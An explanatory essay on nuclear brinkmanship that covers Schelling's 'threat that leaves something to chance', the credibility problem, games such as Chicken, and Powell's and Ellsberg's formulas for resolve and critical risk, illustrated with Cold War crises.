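# Brinkmanship as a Competition in Risk-Taking, from Nuclear Crises to the AI Race

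## Why nuclear-armed states cannot simply threaten war

Brinkmanship means putting pressure on a rival by taking steps that raise the risk of a disaster neither side wants. The idea comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other with nuclear weapons but still had disputes over Berlin, Cuba and much else. Theorists assume both governments considered general nuclear war worse than losing any of these disputes. The American economist Thomas Schelling called such crises a competition in risk-taking, and the political scientist Robert Powell later modelled that competition as a game. The race to build advanced AI raises a similar question, because companies and states may accept a higher chance of catastrophe to stay ahead of rivals.

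A nuclear-armed state has difficulty getting what it wants from another nuclear power by simply threatening to use its weapons. Without that difficulty, raising a risk that both states share would be an odd choice, because a direct threat is more natural. The difficulty begins with how nuclear weapons changed war.

### Hurting without winning

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. A state uses brute force to take or hold territory or to disarm an enemy, and its success depends on how strong the opposition is. The power to hurt gains nothing directly. It is a kind of bargaining power, because it works only if the victim can escape the pain by complying. A kidnapper, for example, does best when the ransom arrives and the hostage goes home unharmed.

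In the great-power wars before 1945, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could hurt the enemy's civilians. German troops in the First World War could not reach French civilians until they had broken the Allied lines. So an army that held its ground also protected the people behind it, and a state that had disarmed its enemy had little left to fear.

Nuclear weapons broke that connection. A state could now devastate enemy cities before defeating the enemy's forces, and the enemy could do the same in return, so victory had become, in Schelling's words, "no assurance against being terribly hurt." Schelling argues that what was new was how quickly the killing could be done and how early in a war it could happen, since the United States, given time, could have exterminated the population of a defenceless Japan in 1945 without nuclear weapons.

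All this depends on the weapons surviving an attack. Schelling observes that two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one has to die. If bombers and missiles are exposed to attack, their deadliness is a reason to strike first. A secure second-strike force, one in which enough nuclear weapons would survive an enemy's first strike to devastate the attacker, removes that reason. A country could have the bomb without having such a force. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the research corporation RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that Western journalists had overestimated the difficulty of a Soviet surprise attack and badly underestimated the difficulty of striking back after one.

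Mutual assured destruction exists when both sides have secure second-strike forces. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats it as a technological condition that American planners of the 1950s and early 1960s saw coming. Neither state can physically protect itself, so each has to dissuade the other from attacking. Slantchev (2005), in *Lecture 9*, a university lecture, points out that the Soviet Union never accepted mutual assured destruction as its doctrine and prepared for a nuclear war it thought it could win, with shelters, stockpiles and evacuation schemes. This outlook may have made Soviet leaders less afraid of nuclear war, but it gave them no means of stopping American warheads.

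### The credibility problem

Political disputes continued after these forces were built, and threats were the main tool left for pursuing those disputes. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, define a threat as a response rule of the form "if you do this, I will do that," where "that" hurts the threatener as well as the target.

Suppose state A announces that it will launch its missiles if state B seizes a disputed district, and B seizes it anyway. A can now accept the loss, or it can launch and have B retaliate against A's cities with its surviving missiles. Launching would be far worse than losing the district, so A does nothing. B can work this out beforehand, so it has no reason to believe the threat. This is called the credibility problem, and it arises because a sane state would not carry out a threat that would lead to its own destruction.

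Bigger weapons do not help, as a little arithmetic shows. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let B value the district at 10, leaving it alone at 0, and disaster at −990, and let *p* be the probability, in B's estimate, that A would launch. Seizing the district is then worth

(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−990) = 10 − 1000*p*.

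If B puts *p* at half a percent, its expected payoff is +5 and it goes ahead. At two percent the payoff is −10 and B holds back. The break-even point is one percent, so a threat this large can deter B even if B thinks A is very unlikely to carry it out. But if B is certain that A would never launch, *p* is zero, and seizing the district is worth 10 however many warheads A adds.

Some nuclear threats are easier to believe than others. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling remarks that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, while some Frenchmen did doubt that the United States would launch its missiles to defend France. A state under attack at home has much less to lose by fighting. Threats are harder to make credible when they are made on behalf of allies or over matters short of survival.

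A threat that people already believe can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Pedestrians stop trucks this way by walking in front of them. In 1956, fear of a Soviet military reaction kept the West out of Hungary, and it mattered little which side a war would have hurt more. Some leaders have therefore tried to seem reckless enough to be believed. Richard Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he was capable of anything, which he called the Madman Theory. According to Slantchev, it failed, and other such attempts face the same obstacle, because an opponent who knows that a leader gains by seeming mad will suspect an act.

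Each side can do the other more harm than the other could gain from any conflict, and both keep this power even when their arsenals are equal. Schelling contrasts this with equal armies, which can hold each other in place: "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not." A's ability to burn B's cities saves none of A's own. This explains why both sides are afraid, but not which one should give way. Position is part of the answer. In a story that Schelling repeats, someone reminded the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that Berlin was not worth a war to him either, and Khrushchev replied that it was the West that would have to cross a frontier. Powell looks for the rest of the answer in each side's resolve, which he defines as how much danger it would accept in order to prevail.

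### Massive retaliation

The credibility problem became public in American policy on 12 January 1954, when John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that meeting each communist move with local forces was ruinously expensive. Alpha History's *John Foster Dulles on “massive retaliatory power” (1954)* reproduces his argument. Households lock their doors and rely on the police to punish burglars instead of posting an armed guard in every home. The United States would likewise rely chiefly on its capacity to retaliate "instantly, by means and at places of our choosing." Dulles promised "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost." The policy became known as massive retaliation.

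Threatening nuclear war had made most sense while the United States could strike the Soviet Union and escape a comparable blow. The introduction to a magazine version of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* described that period as a simple "one-move-and-I'll-shoot" situation, and noted that the Russians had since possessed the hydrogen bomb for more than five years. As American cities came within Soviet reach, a promise to answer a border war in Asia with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union also meant risking New York.

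Doubts about the doctrine surfaced almost at once. Ten weeks after the speech, Americans were still arguing over what Dulles had meant, according to Time's *The New Focus* (1954). Time's *Emphasis on Capacity* quotes him telling reporters, "In no place did I say we would retaliate instantly." He explained that the essential thing was the capacity to do so. This was a significant concession, because the capacity to retaliate deters only adversaries who expect it to be used.

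By 1957 Dulles was writing in *Foreign Affairs* about defences near the Soviet and Chinese borders that could stop an ordinary invasion, forcing the aggressor to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war. Schelling approved of the change because it left that awful decision to the other side, and he judged in *Arms and Influence* that massive retaliation had been "in decline almost from its enunciation in 1954." During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy built up conventional forces in Europe to have "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action," as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*. More troops postponed that choice, but a side that was losing the conventional battle would still have had to face it.

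### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent such disputes compactly. In the tables below, A picks a row and B picks a column. Each cell lists A's ranking of the outcome, then B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell likened Dulles's brinkmanship to Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver does best by driving straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash.

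| Chicken | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from Chicken only in the order of the two lowest ranks. Its worst outcome is cooperating alone, so each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both end up with their second-worst outcome (2) when they could have had their second-best (3). Arms races are a common example. Each state prefers to arm whether or not its rival does, but both would rather that neither armed than that both did.

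| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A does not cooperate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a Stag Hunt, every player's first choice is joint restraint, and a player abandons it only from fear that the other will. The game is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Two states with vulnerable missiles may be in this position if neither wants war but each would rather strike first than be struck.

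| Stag Hunt | B shows restraint | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A acts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Reassurance can be enough for cooperation in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who is sure the other will cooperate still gains by defecting. A dispute between states with secure second-strike forces is a game of Chicken as long as both would rather lose the dispute than suffer disaster.

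### Who swerves, and the trouble with throwing away the wheel

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two obvious equilibria. Either A stands firm and B yields, or B stands firm and A yields. The table is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Slantchev adds that if both drivers knew who would swerve, that driver would have no reason to turn up.

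Real contests therefore involve incomplete information, meaning that a player does not know something relevant about the other. Slantchev imagines opponents who range from timid to foolhardy. Each driver knows their own temperament but can only guess at the other's. Boasting does not reveal a driver's temperament, because a timid driver can boast too.

With the earlier numbers, this can end in a crash even if both players reason correctly. A gets 10 for winning, 0 if both swerve, −10 for swerving alone and −990 for a collision. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B stands firm. Standing firm is worth 10 − 1000*q* to A, and swerving is worth −10*q*, so A should stand firm whenever *q* is below 1/99, or about one percent. If B has the same payoffs and each is that confident the other will swerve, both stand firm and die because each misjudged the other.

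A driver in a game of chicken can remove the other driver's doubt by giving up his own ability to swerve. If he pulls off his steering wheel and waves it out of the window, the other driver, who can still swerve, has every reason to do so. Schelling finds the same principle in the general who burns the bridge behind his own troops. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader on Taiwan, did something similar when he moved many of his best soldiers to Quemoy, a small island that they could hardly have evacuated under fire. If the island had been attacked, they would have had to fight, and Washington would probably have had to help them. The advantage goes to the side that leaves its rival what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision.

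Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it in time. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil, but does not tell the Americans. A driver can also defend against the tactic by wearing a blindfold, because a move he cannot see will not influence him. When governments try the tactic, their rivals will also suspect that they can still back down. Schelling doubted that the Soviet leadership would ever believe Washington had given up the ability to reconsider.

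The greater danger is that both drivers can remove their steering wheels. Whoever commits first wins, so each has a motive to hurry, and both may do it before either sees that the other has. Both commitments are then credible, and a crash is certain. Slantchev thinks leaders would more likely avoid such a final step and quietly keep a way out. But each would expect the other to have kept one too, and might therefore keep going until they collided.

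## The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) answered the credibility problem with what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. State A cannot make State B believe that it would launch its missiles over a disputed district. But it can send troops into the district, put its bombers on alert or sail its ships close to B's. Each step makes it a little more likely that a false alarm, a clash between patrols or a frightened officer will start a war that neither government wants. B therefore has something to fear even if it is certain that A would never decide to launch.

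A can reasonably take a small risk of war over the district, even though starting a war would not be worth it. With the district worth 10 to each side and disaster −990, as before, a step with a half-percent chance of disaster has an expected loss of about 5, so A comes out ahead if the step persuades B to leave. B can make the same calculation, so it has reason to believe that A will take the step. One step may not be enough, because B faces the same expected loss and also values the district at 10. But A can take another step or let the danger continue, and the danger ends only when one of them gives way.

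### Scaling a threat down

Schelling first considered why anyone would threaten less than the worst they could do. Unlike a promise, which its maker has to fulfill when it succeeds, a threat hurts its maker when it fails. Someone who was sure a threat would work could threaten to destroy the world over a minor dispute and lose nothing.

In practice threats fail for many reasons. A may have misjudged what B wants, the message may not get through, or B may already have committed itself. Let *f* be the chance that B seizes the district whatever A threatens, and let *r* be the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose that A has some way of binding itself to *r* beforehand. A gets 10 if the threat works. If it fails, A loses the district, which counts as 0, and also faces a chance *r* of −990. The threat is then worth

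(1 − *f*) × 10 − *f* × *r* × 990.

With *f* at five percent, a threat of certain war (*r* = 1) is worth −40 to A, which would do better to make no threat and give up the district. A threat of a two percent risk is worth about 8.5, and it still deters B, whose break-even point was one percent. Any *r* between one and about 19 percent leaves A better off than making no threat. A's best choice is the smallest risk that still deters B.

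This calculation assumes that the threat is equally likely to fail whatever the size of the risk. Schelling compares it to a world with two kinds of burglar, where a modest chance of prison deters those who steal for money and nothing deters those who steal for fun. If burglars instead vary in how easily they are deterred, a bigger risk deters more of them, and A has to weigh that gain against the greater danger when the threat fails.

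A bigger difficulty is the assumption that A can bind itself. Suppose A announces that if B seizes the district, it will draw a number from one to a hundred and launch if the number is one or two. B seizes the district and A draws a two. A now faces the same choice as before, and it does nothing. As long as A makes the last decision itself, a threat of a two percent chance of deliberate war is no more believable than a threat of certain war.

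### Why the risk has to escape control

Schelling points out that a government which threatens that it "may" retaliate is also saying that it may not, and so admits that it has kept the power to decide. If the rival goes ahead and the government holds back, it only confirms what the rival suspected. A threat that leaves something to chance instead takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty must come from something outside the threatener's control, such as an accident, a third party or a flaw in how a government makes decisions. Powell calls the resulting danger autonomous risk, the chance that disaster comes about even though no side chooses it.

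The popular advice to "keep the enemy guessing" is therefore sound only in some circumstances. An enemy guessing about A's motives will probably conclude that A would rather not commit suicide. But the enemy has good reason to be unsure if A's troops are so entangled in a neutral country that A itself cannot tell whether it could avoid a fight there.

Some of this chance comes from how governments work. A hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are ready and how forcefully one adviser speaks. An officer with delegated authority may choose differently from a president who has a cabinet to consult. Secrecy limits how much anyone can prepare. Schelling thought that even an orderly government with fairly cool-headed leaders was an imperfect decision system, though he did not expect any government to publicize this.

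He also thought the danger could deter without anyone intending it to. Suppose Soviet leaders noticed that American forces went on alert whenever Moscow pressured a neighbour, and that an alert made a false alarm more dangerous. The chance of war would then rise when they applied pressure and fall when they stopped, so they would have a reason for restraint even if they did not believe Washington's stated threats. A crisis that ended peacefully would not prove the danger imaginary, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette does not prove that the gun is safe.

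A government cannot raise the risk of war just by talking about it. Announcing that it was two percent ready for general war yesterday and is seven percent ready today would not sway its opponent. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure they can control events, such as widening a conflict, bringing in new weapons or taking on a headstrong ally.

### The climbers and the chessboard

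Schelling's best-known illustration of this, in *Arms and Influence*, has two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. One wants to intimidate the other. Threatening to jump would be useless, since the jumper would die too. Moving closer to the edge is also useless if the ground is firm, the air is still and neither climber ever gets dizzy, because it endangers nobody. It becomes frightening when the stones are loose and the wind is gusting, because the climber who moves closer may fall by accident and drag the other down.

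This is why Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, and rejected the usual image of a sharp edge where one can stand, look down and decide whether to jump. Neither a person on the slope nor the onlookers can tell exactly how much more dangerous the next step will be.

His other illustration is a game of chess with an extra outcome called disaster, which is worse for both players than losing. At first, disaster follows automatically when a knight and a queen of opposite colours are both across the centre line. Good players never let this happen, because one of them would have to knowingly make the move that causes it. White can keep Black's queen on her own side by getting a knight across the line first. The penalty then works like an ordinary rule against moving the queen across, and the game is as safe as it was before.

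Schelling then gives the referee a die. When the knight and the queen are both across the line, the referee rolls it. A one ends the game in disaster, and any other number lets play go on. If both pieces are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again. Black can now sensibly bring the queen over while White's knight is already there, because the move carries only a one-in-six chance of disaster and may frighten White into pulling the knight back.

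The danger grows quickly if neither player retreats. The chance of surviving *n* rolls is (5/6)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk of disaster is about 17 percent after one roll, 31 after two, 42 after three and 52 after four. Two players who would each have refused an even chance of disaster at the start can reach one roll by roll. A player whose queen cannot retreat has an odd advantage, because only the opponent can then stop the rolling.

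According to Powell, brinkmanship requires an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and steps they can take to make that outcome more likely. Chess with the die meets both conditions. Without the die, the game still has a terrible outcome, but the players cannot raise the risk of it gradually, because every move short of the fatal one carries no risk.

### Setting the danger going

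A state that wants to keep a rival out can prepare the danger in advance and wait, and nothing happens if the rival never moves. Making a rival leave is harder because the state has to act first. Schelling calls this second kind of threat compellent. It usually works by imposing the punishment until the other side complies. Nobody would start a certain disaster for this purpose, but a state might create a moderate risk of one. A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will not be believed, but one who starts rocking the boat may be.

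The ideal device would be a small black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on a certain number, the box starts a general war. The owner shows the rival how the box works, turns it on and proves that only the rival's compliance will stop it. The daily chance of war has to be low because the owner faces the same risk. Even a one percent risk per week compounds to about 41 percent over a year.

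A threat also creates some danger before the rival can comply. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and says that they will both die unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Even if the hitchhiker gives in at once, the car speeds for a few seconds. Let *a* be the fraction of the risk *r* that A runs even if B complies. A successful threat is then worth 10 − 1000 × *a* × *r* to A. Suppose *a* is one half. B will not leave unless *r* is at least one percent. If *r* is above two percent, A loses even when the threat succeeds, whereas in ordinary deterrence too large a threat is merely superfluous.

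A's threat works better if A cannot stop the danger once it has begun. If A can stop it, B may stand firm in the hope that A will lose its nerve first. An automatic mechanism gives B less reason to wait, so it may be safer. But real governments have nothing like the black box. They have armies and navies, which they can usually call back, so a crisis tends to become what Schelling called a war of nerves.

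### Wars that might spread

Limited war is the nearest practical substitute for the box. Schelling saw Western troops in Europe as "a graduated series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism." The usual view was that they were a single trip wire that would set off a nuclear war if Soviet forces crossed it. On Schelling's view, the daily chance of a general war rose as an invader advanced, so the troops could deter an attack even if nobody expected them to defeat it.

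This kind of deterrence is also more forgiving of mistakes. If A has threatened certain war and B attacks because of a misunderstanding, A must either start the war or lose its credibility. If A has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war, it can carry out the threat and still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding that war. B can improve that chance by withdrawing. The drawback is that a smaller risk is also less frightening.

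President Kennedy reasoned similarly during the Berlin crisis of 1961, as Pauly and McDermott recount in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). He wrote to the NATO commander that the Soviets would take the danger of nuclear war seriously only after seeing that the alliance was ready to fight at a lower level. The possible measures included air operations and a few nuclear strikes to show resolve. Kennedy accepted that the allies would only partly control what followed, and that such strikes might provoke a full pre-emptive attack.

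Powell distinguishes two meanings of "out of control" in such a war. In the first, events are beyond the joint control of both governments. A radar may mistake a flock of birds for missiles, for example, and the two governments could not rule that out even if they did their best to cooperate. In the second, each government fully controls its own forces but not its rival's, so A worries about what B will decide to do. Someone still has to choose disaster in this second case, so the credibility problem returns, because B's retaliation is no more credible than A's was.

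Powell also distinguishes raising the risk to coerce a rival from taking a risky action for some other reason. A state may scatter its bombers so that they would survive an attack, or reinforce its troops to win a battle. Either move may make disaster more likely and may put pressure on the rival, but it is brinkmanship only if the government is using the danger to coerce.

The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 had worked because it was risky, but he offered this as an opinion, and the troops were also there to support the Lebanese government. Leaders in some crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk, which Powell modeled in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). Earlier accounts of brinkmanship had given military strength almost no role. In the model in *Conflicts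 That Leave Something to Chance* (2025), states likewise fight a conventional war over something they both want, knowing that it could escalate to a nuclear exchange by accident or inadvertently.

### Limited retaliation and feigned madness

Limited retaliation can look similar but is a different strategy. A state using it would destroy one enemy city each day until the enemy gave in. The pressure comes from the damage the state deliberately inflicts and the prospect of more. The strategy doesn't depend on accidents, and it works best if both sides keep firm control, because the enemy has to believe that giving in will save its remaining cities. Pauly and McDermott explain that Powell analysed the two strategies separately, using a punishment model for escalation that leaders control and a risk model for escalation that they do not.

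A small risk of disaster can carry about the same expected loss as limited but certain damage. Schelling called a one percent weekly risk of enormous disaster "somewhat similar" to weekly damage equal to one percent of that disaster. But lowering the probability of a disaster reduces both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, whereas making a strike smaller may reduce one side's losses more than the other's.

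A single act can also combine them. Schelling imagined a European country with a few nuclear weapons that wanted Soviet troops out of Hungary. Each day it would send a missile over the Soviet Union with a warhead that would explode at random unless someone shot it down. The explosions would be a punishment, but he thought the main pressure would come from the chance that these flights, and the Soviet response to them, would lead to general war.

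Feigned madness also differs from a threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who pretends to be mad is still threatening a deliberate attack, while hiding that he is in full control. If the rival sees through the act, he has nothing left to fear. A threat that leaves something to chance stays dangerous even when the rival fully understands it, because the risk of losing control is real.

Nixon's Madman Theory shows the difference. In October 1969 he had eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons fly towards Soviet airspace, turn away and circle nearby. He also told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head at the Soviet ambassador and say that the president was out of control. The North Vietnamese were not fooled. Pauly and McDermott quote a senior Vietnamese diplomat, Nguyen Co Thach, who later explained that Nixon could hardly threaten them with a big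 stick while withdrawing American troops, because with each withdrawal "the stick becomes smaller and smaller."

The same operation also created real danger that was not part of the staged threat. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that a classified Air Force report called the operation unsafe. These hazards were autonomous risk, but they gave Nixon no leverage because a rival has to notice a danger to be frightened by it.

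A state gives in to a threat because it expects to be safer afterwards. If Hanoi had thought Nixon was deranged, it would have had little reason to believe that concessions would stop him. A threat that leaves something to chance works only if the rival is unsure whether disaster will come but fairly confident that yielding will make it less likely.

### Can chance come from a leader's choice?

Pauly and McDermott object that Schelling's theory leaves out the people who would have to start a nuclear war. Two aircraft can collide by accident, and a warhead might accidentally explode, but neither event launches a retaliatory strike. Unless somebody has built a doomsday machine, a leader still has to give the order. Rational leaders will not give it, so it is unclear why an accident should frighten anyone. Powell noticed the same gap in 1985, writing that the threat that leaves something to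 chance "relies on a particular irrational act." He thought the act implausible and concluded that there was therefore nothing to leave to chance.

Pauly and McDermott reply that it is quite plausible, because frightened and angry people do irrational things. Leaders can keep the power to choose and still be unable to say beforehand what they will choose. Rivals know this about each other, which is enough to create leverage. Pauly and McDermott describe three mechanisms, which can overlap.

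Accidents are the most familiar source of risk. Leaders can make them more likely by moving forces closer to the enemy, raising alert levels or giving field commanders more freedom to fire. Accidents are dangerous because of what people may do next. In the paper's version of the cliff, a climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps injured, and has to decide whether to climb back or go further down. Leaders are also poorly placed to judge this danger, because they tend to overestimate their control and to see a rival's blunders as parts of a plan.

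Another mechanism is loss of self-control, as when a leader panics, lashes out in revenge or acts on a false alarm. Schelling wrote that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly. Pauly and McDermott call this naive about revenge, which people often find rewarding in itself. Diplomats have sometimes exploited such feelings. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, answered that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops."

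The remaining mechanism is a lack of control over others, whether subordinates, allies or the enemy. In September 1944 the head of Britain's air force ordered Arthur Harris, who led its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and in October oil targets received only six percent of his bomb tonnage. An officer with authority over nuclear weapons could also disobey orders. In a limited war, one side might also cross one of the other's red lines without knowing it and leave the next decision to an enraged government.

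Pauly and McDermott's most striking example dates from 1757, when the French general Montcalm besieged the British at Fort William Henry in North America. He warned them that once his cannon had fired, he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. This threat left something to chance, and Montcalm meant to benefit from it. The British held out for another week and then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. Their surrender was supposed to end the danger, which Montcalm had described honestly. But his allies had come for plunder and felt that the terms cheated them of it, so they attacked the departing column and caused dozens of casualties.

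Much of Schelling's argument survives the objection. His 1960 list of ways that war might begin includes the panic, madness, mischief and misread intentions behind the three mechanisms. He also wrote there of "ordinary human limitations on the intellectual and emotional ability" of people making decisions on the brink, and the climbers in his analogy can get dizzy. His argument needs a risk that the threatener cannot simply switch off at the last moment. A president who cannot predict his own reaction to a burning city creates such a risk about as well as a faulty radar does. Powell's two conditions also hold, since they require only that some steps make disaster more likely, whether through machines or through people's emotions.

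The objection is more damaging to the idea that both sides can measure and adjust the danger. Unlike the odds of a die roll, the odds that a particular leader will lose his temper are unknown. They depend on the person and on what he has experienced during the crisis, and they may jump after a long period of little apparent change. It is also unclear whether emotion will make him more or less willing to take risks. Pauly and McDermott cite research in which anger made people more willing and fear made them less so, and a nuclear crisis produces plenty of both. This supports their claim that leaders are unpredictable, but it does not show how likely a leader is to order a suicidal attack. Most of their cases involve conventional forces, where giving way to anger did not mean destroying one's own country.

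Pauly and McDermott's account also changes what would count as evidence of brinkmanship. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann have called brinkmanship a myth, and some studies find that leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott answer that such efforts don't disprove brinkmanship, because chance remains even when leaders do their best to stay in control. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If the danger can lie entirely in a leader's state of mind, careful behaviour no longer counts against the claim that fear of losing control decided a crisis. Historians would need evidence of what each side believed at the time about the other's composure.

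## Resolve and the bidding of risk

To explain which side gives way, Powell starts with resolve, the largest probability of disaster a side would accept in return for certain victory if disaster does not happen. Powell calculates resolve from three numbers and then uses it in a model in which states bid against each other by raising the risk of disaster.

### A formula for resolve

Suppose a state would gain *w* by prevailing in a dispute, lose *s* by submitting and lose *d* in a disaster, with *d* greater than *s*. If it submits now, its payoff is −*s*. If it runs a risk *r* of disaster and is then sure to win, its expected payoff is (1 − *r*)*w* − *rd*. Running the risk is at least as good as submitting when

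(1 − *r*)*w* − *rd* ≥ −*s*.

This rearranges to *w* + *s* ≥ *r*(*w* + *d*), so the largest acceptable risk is

*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

With *w* = 10, *s* = 10 and *d* = 190, resolve is 20/200, or 10 percent. As a check, a 10 percent risk of disaster with certain victory otherwise is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 190 = −10, the same as submitting.

The numerator is the difference in value between winning and submitting, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and disaster. A state's resolve therefore rises when it values victory more or when submission would be worse, and falls when disaster would be worse. In the earlier dispute over a district, B's resolve is 10/1000, which matches its break-even point of one percent.

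Resolve in this sense depends on the dispute as well as on the government. A government might accept an 80 percent risk to avoid its own overthrow but less than one percent in a dispute over a distant border. Two states with equally destructive arsenals can differ in resolve because one may have more to lose by giving way.

The definition also assumes that a state knows it will win once it has run a given risk, but no state has that guarantee in a real crisis. A state with a resolve of 10 percent may sensibly quit long before the danger reaches 10 percent, because it could run the risk and still lose the dispute.

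### Ellsberg's critical risk

The ratio is older than Powell's model. The economist Daniel Ellsberg called it "critical risk" in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. In the lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a victim can resist or comply, and the blackmailer can accept a refusal or punish it. The victim's critical risk is the probability of punishment at which resisting and complying look equally good. A threat succeeds if the victim thinks punishment is more likely than that. Ellsberg suggested that blackmailers could make their threats more plausible by binding themselves, by putting up a forfeit, by leaving the victim unsure what a rational blackmailer would do, or by seeming irrational.

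Another lecture in the series dealt with surprise attack. The Harvard Crimson's *Atomic War Possible In Spite of Danger, Ellsberg Asserts* reported his warning that the Soviet Union might attack if Khrushchev came to believe there was some probability of an American first strike. Ellsberg set out the reasoning in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). Let *P* be the value of peace to Soviet leaders, *F* the value of striking first and *V* the value of being struck first. If they wait, they get *P* or *V*, depending on what the Americans do. Waiting and striking are equally good when the probability of an American attack is

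(*P* − *F*)/(*P* − *V*).

If the Soviet Union values peace at 0, striking first at −100 and being struck first at −200, its critical risk is 50 percent. Suppose the United States then puts missiles on exposed bases in Europe. The Soviets could destroy most of these in a surprise attack, so striking first would still be worth about −100. But an American first strike would do far more damage, and the value of being struck first might fall to −400. The critical risk would drop to 25 percent, so a weaker suspicion of an American attack would be enough to make a Soviet attack look sensible. Ellsberg concluded that such missiles could make deterrence less reliable even though they added to American firepower. Submarines and hardened missile sites would have the opposite effect, because they would make a Soviet first strike less attractive without making an American one much more attractive.

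Ellsberg's fraction has the same form as Powell's. In both, the numerator is the good outcome of the gamble minus the safe alternative, and the denominator is the good outcome minus the bad one. But Ellsberg measured the chance that an opponent would choose to punish or strike, whereas Powell measures the chance that a crisis will get out of control. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) had already given resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory.

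*"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970), a draft paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, used critical risk to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union in 1962 but not on North Vietnam in 1965. The North Vietnamese leaders cared so much about the South that they would have needed to be very sure of worse punishment before they gave in. They were also less convinced than the Soviets that the punishment would come. Washington could do little to change either judgement, so its bombing left the perceived risk below the critical risk.

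### Recklessness, strength and fear of gambles

A resolved government may dislike every risk it takes. In Powell's account of brinkmanship, states raise the danger reluctantly, and only because they are even more reluctant to back down. Cautious behaviour in a crisis is therefore compatible with brinkmanship. The political scientist Richard Betts called the strategy based on Schelling's idea "risk-maximizing", and the historian Marc Trachtenberg also thought brinkmanship implied that leaders would be eager to run risks. Powell considers this a misunderstanding.

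A reckless leader, by contrast, ignores or underestimates the danger. Suppose a leader with a resolve of 10 percent takes a step that carries a 20 percent risk because an adviser estimated the risk at 5 percent. The leader's resolve has not changed, and an accurate estimate would have prevented the step. But some traits that look like recklessness do change resolve. A ruler who cares little about the population, or expects to survive in a bunker, has a smaller *d*. If *d* falls from 190 to 90 in the example, resolve doubles to 20 percent.

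This distinction also matters for the Madman Theory. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) argues that some kinds of perceived madness may help a leader coerce others while other kinds may not, and that earlier research mostly left the term vague or defined it narrowly. Powell's formula suggests one reason to separate these kinds. A rival who thinks a leader is extremely attached to the disputed territory will infer a large *w* and *s*, and therefore high resolve, but learns nothing about either value from thinking that the leader cannot follow an argument.

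Military strength does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only by changing what the outcomes are worth or how the contest works. A state that builds its first secure second-strike force greatly increases its rival's *d* and so reduces the rival's resolve. Further warheads have little effect, because the rival already expects devastation. Conventional forces may lower the cost of the fighting that creates the risk. When Powell applies his model to a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state, he sets this cost at 1 percent of the cost of disaster for the United States and 10 percent for the small state.

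A weak state can have more resolve than a stronger opponent. Suppose its regime would lose 150 by submitting, because it would be overthrown, and its other payoffs are *w* = 10 and *d* = 190. Its resolve is 160/200, or 80 percent, against 10 percent for a stronger opponent with the original payoffs. For this reason, Powell expects nuclear weapons to protect small states from attempts to overthrow their governments. In 2015 he noted that military strength matters so little in the usual models largely by assumption.

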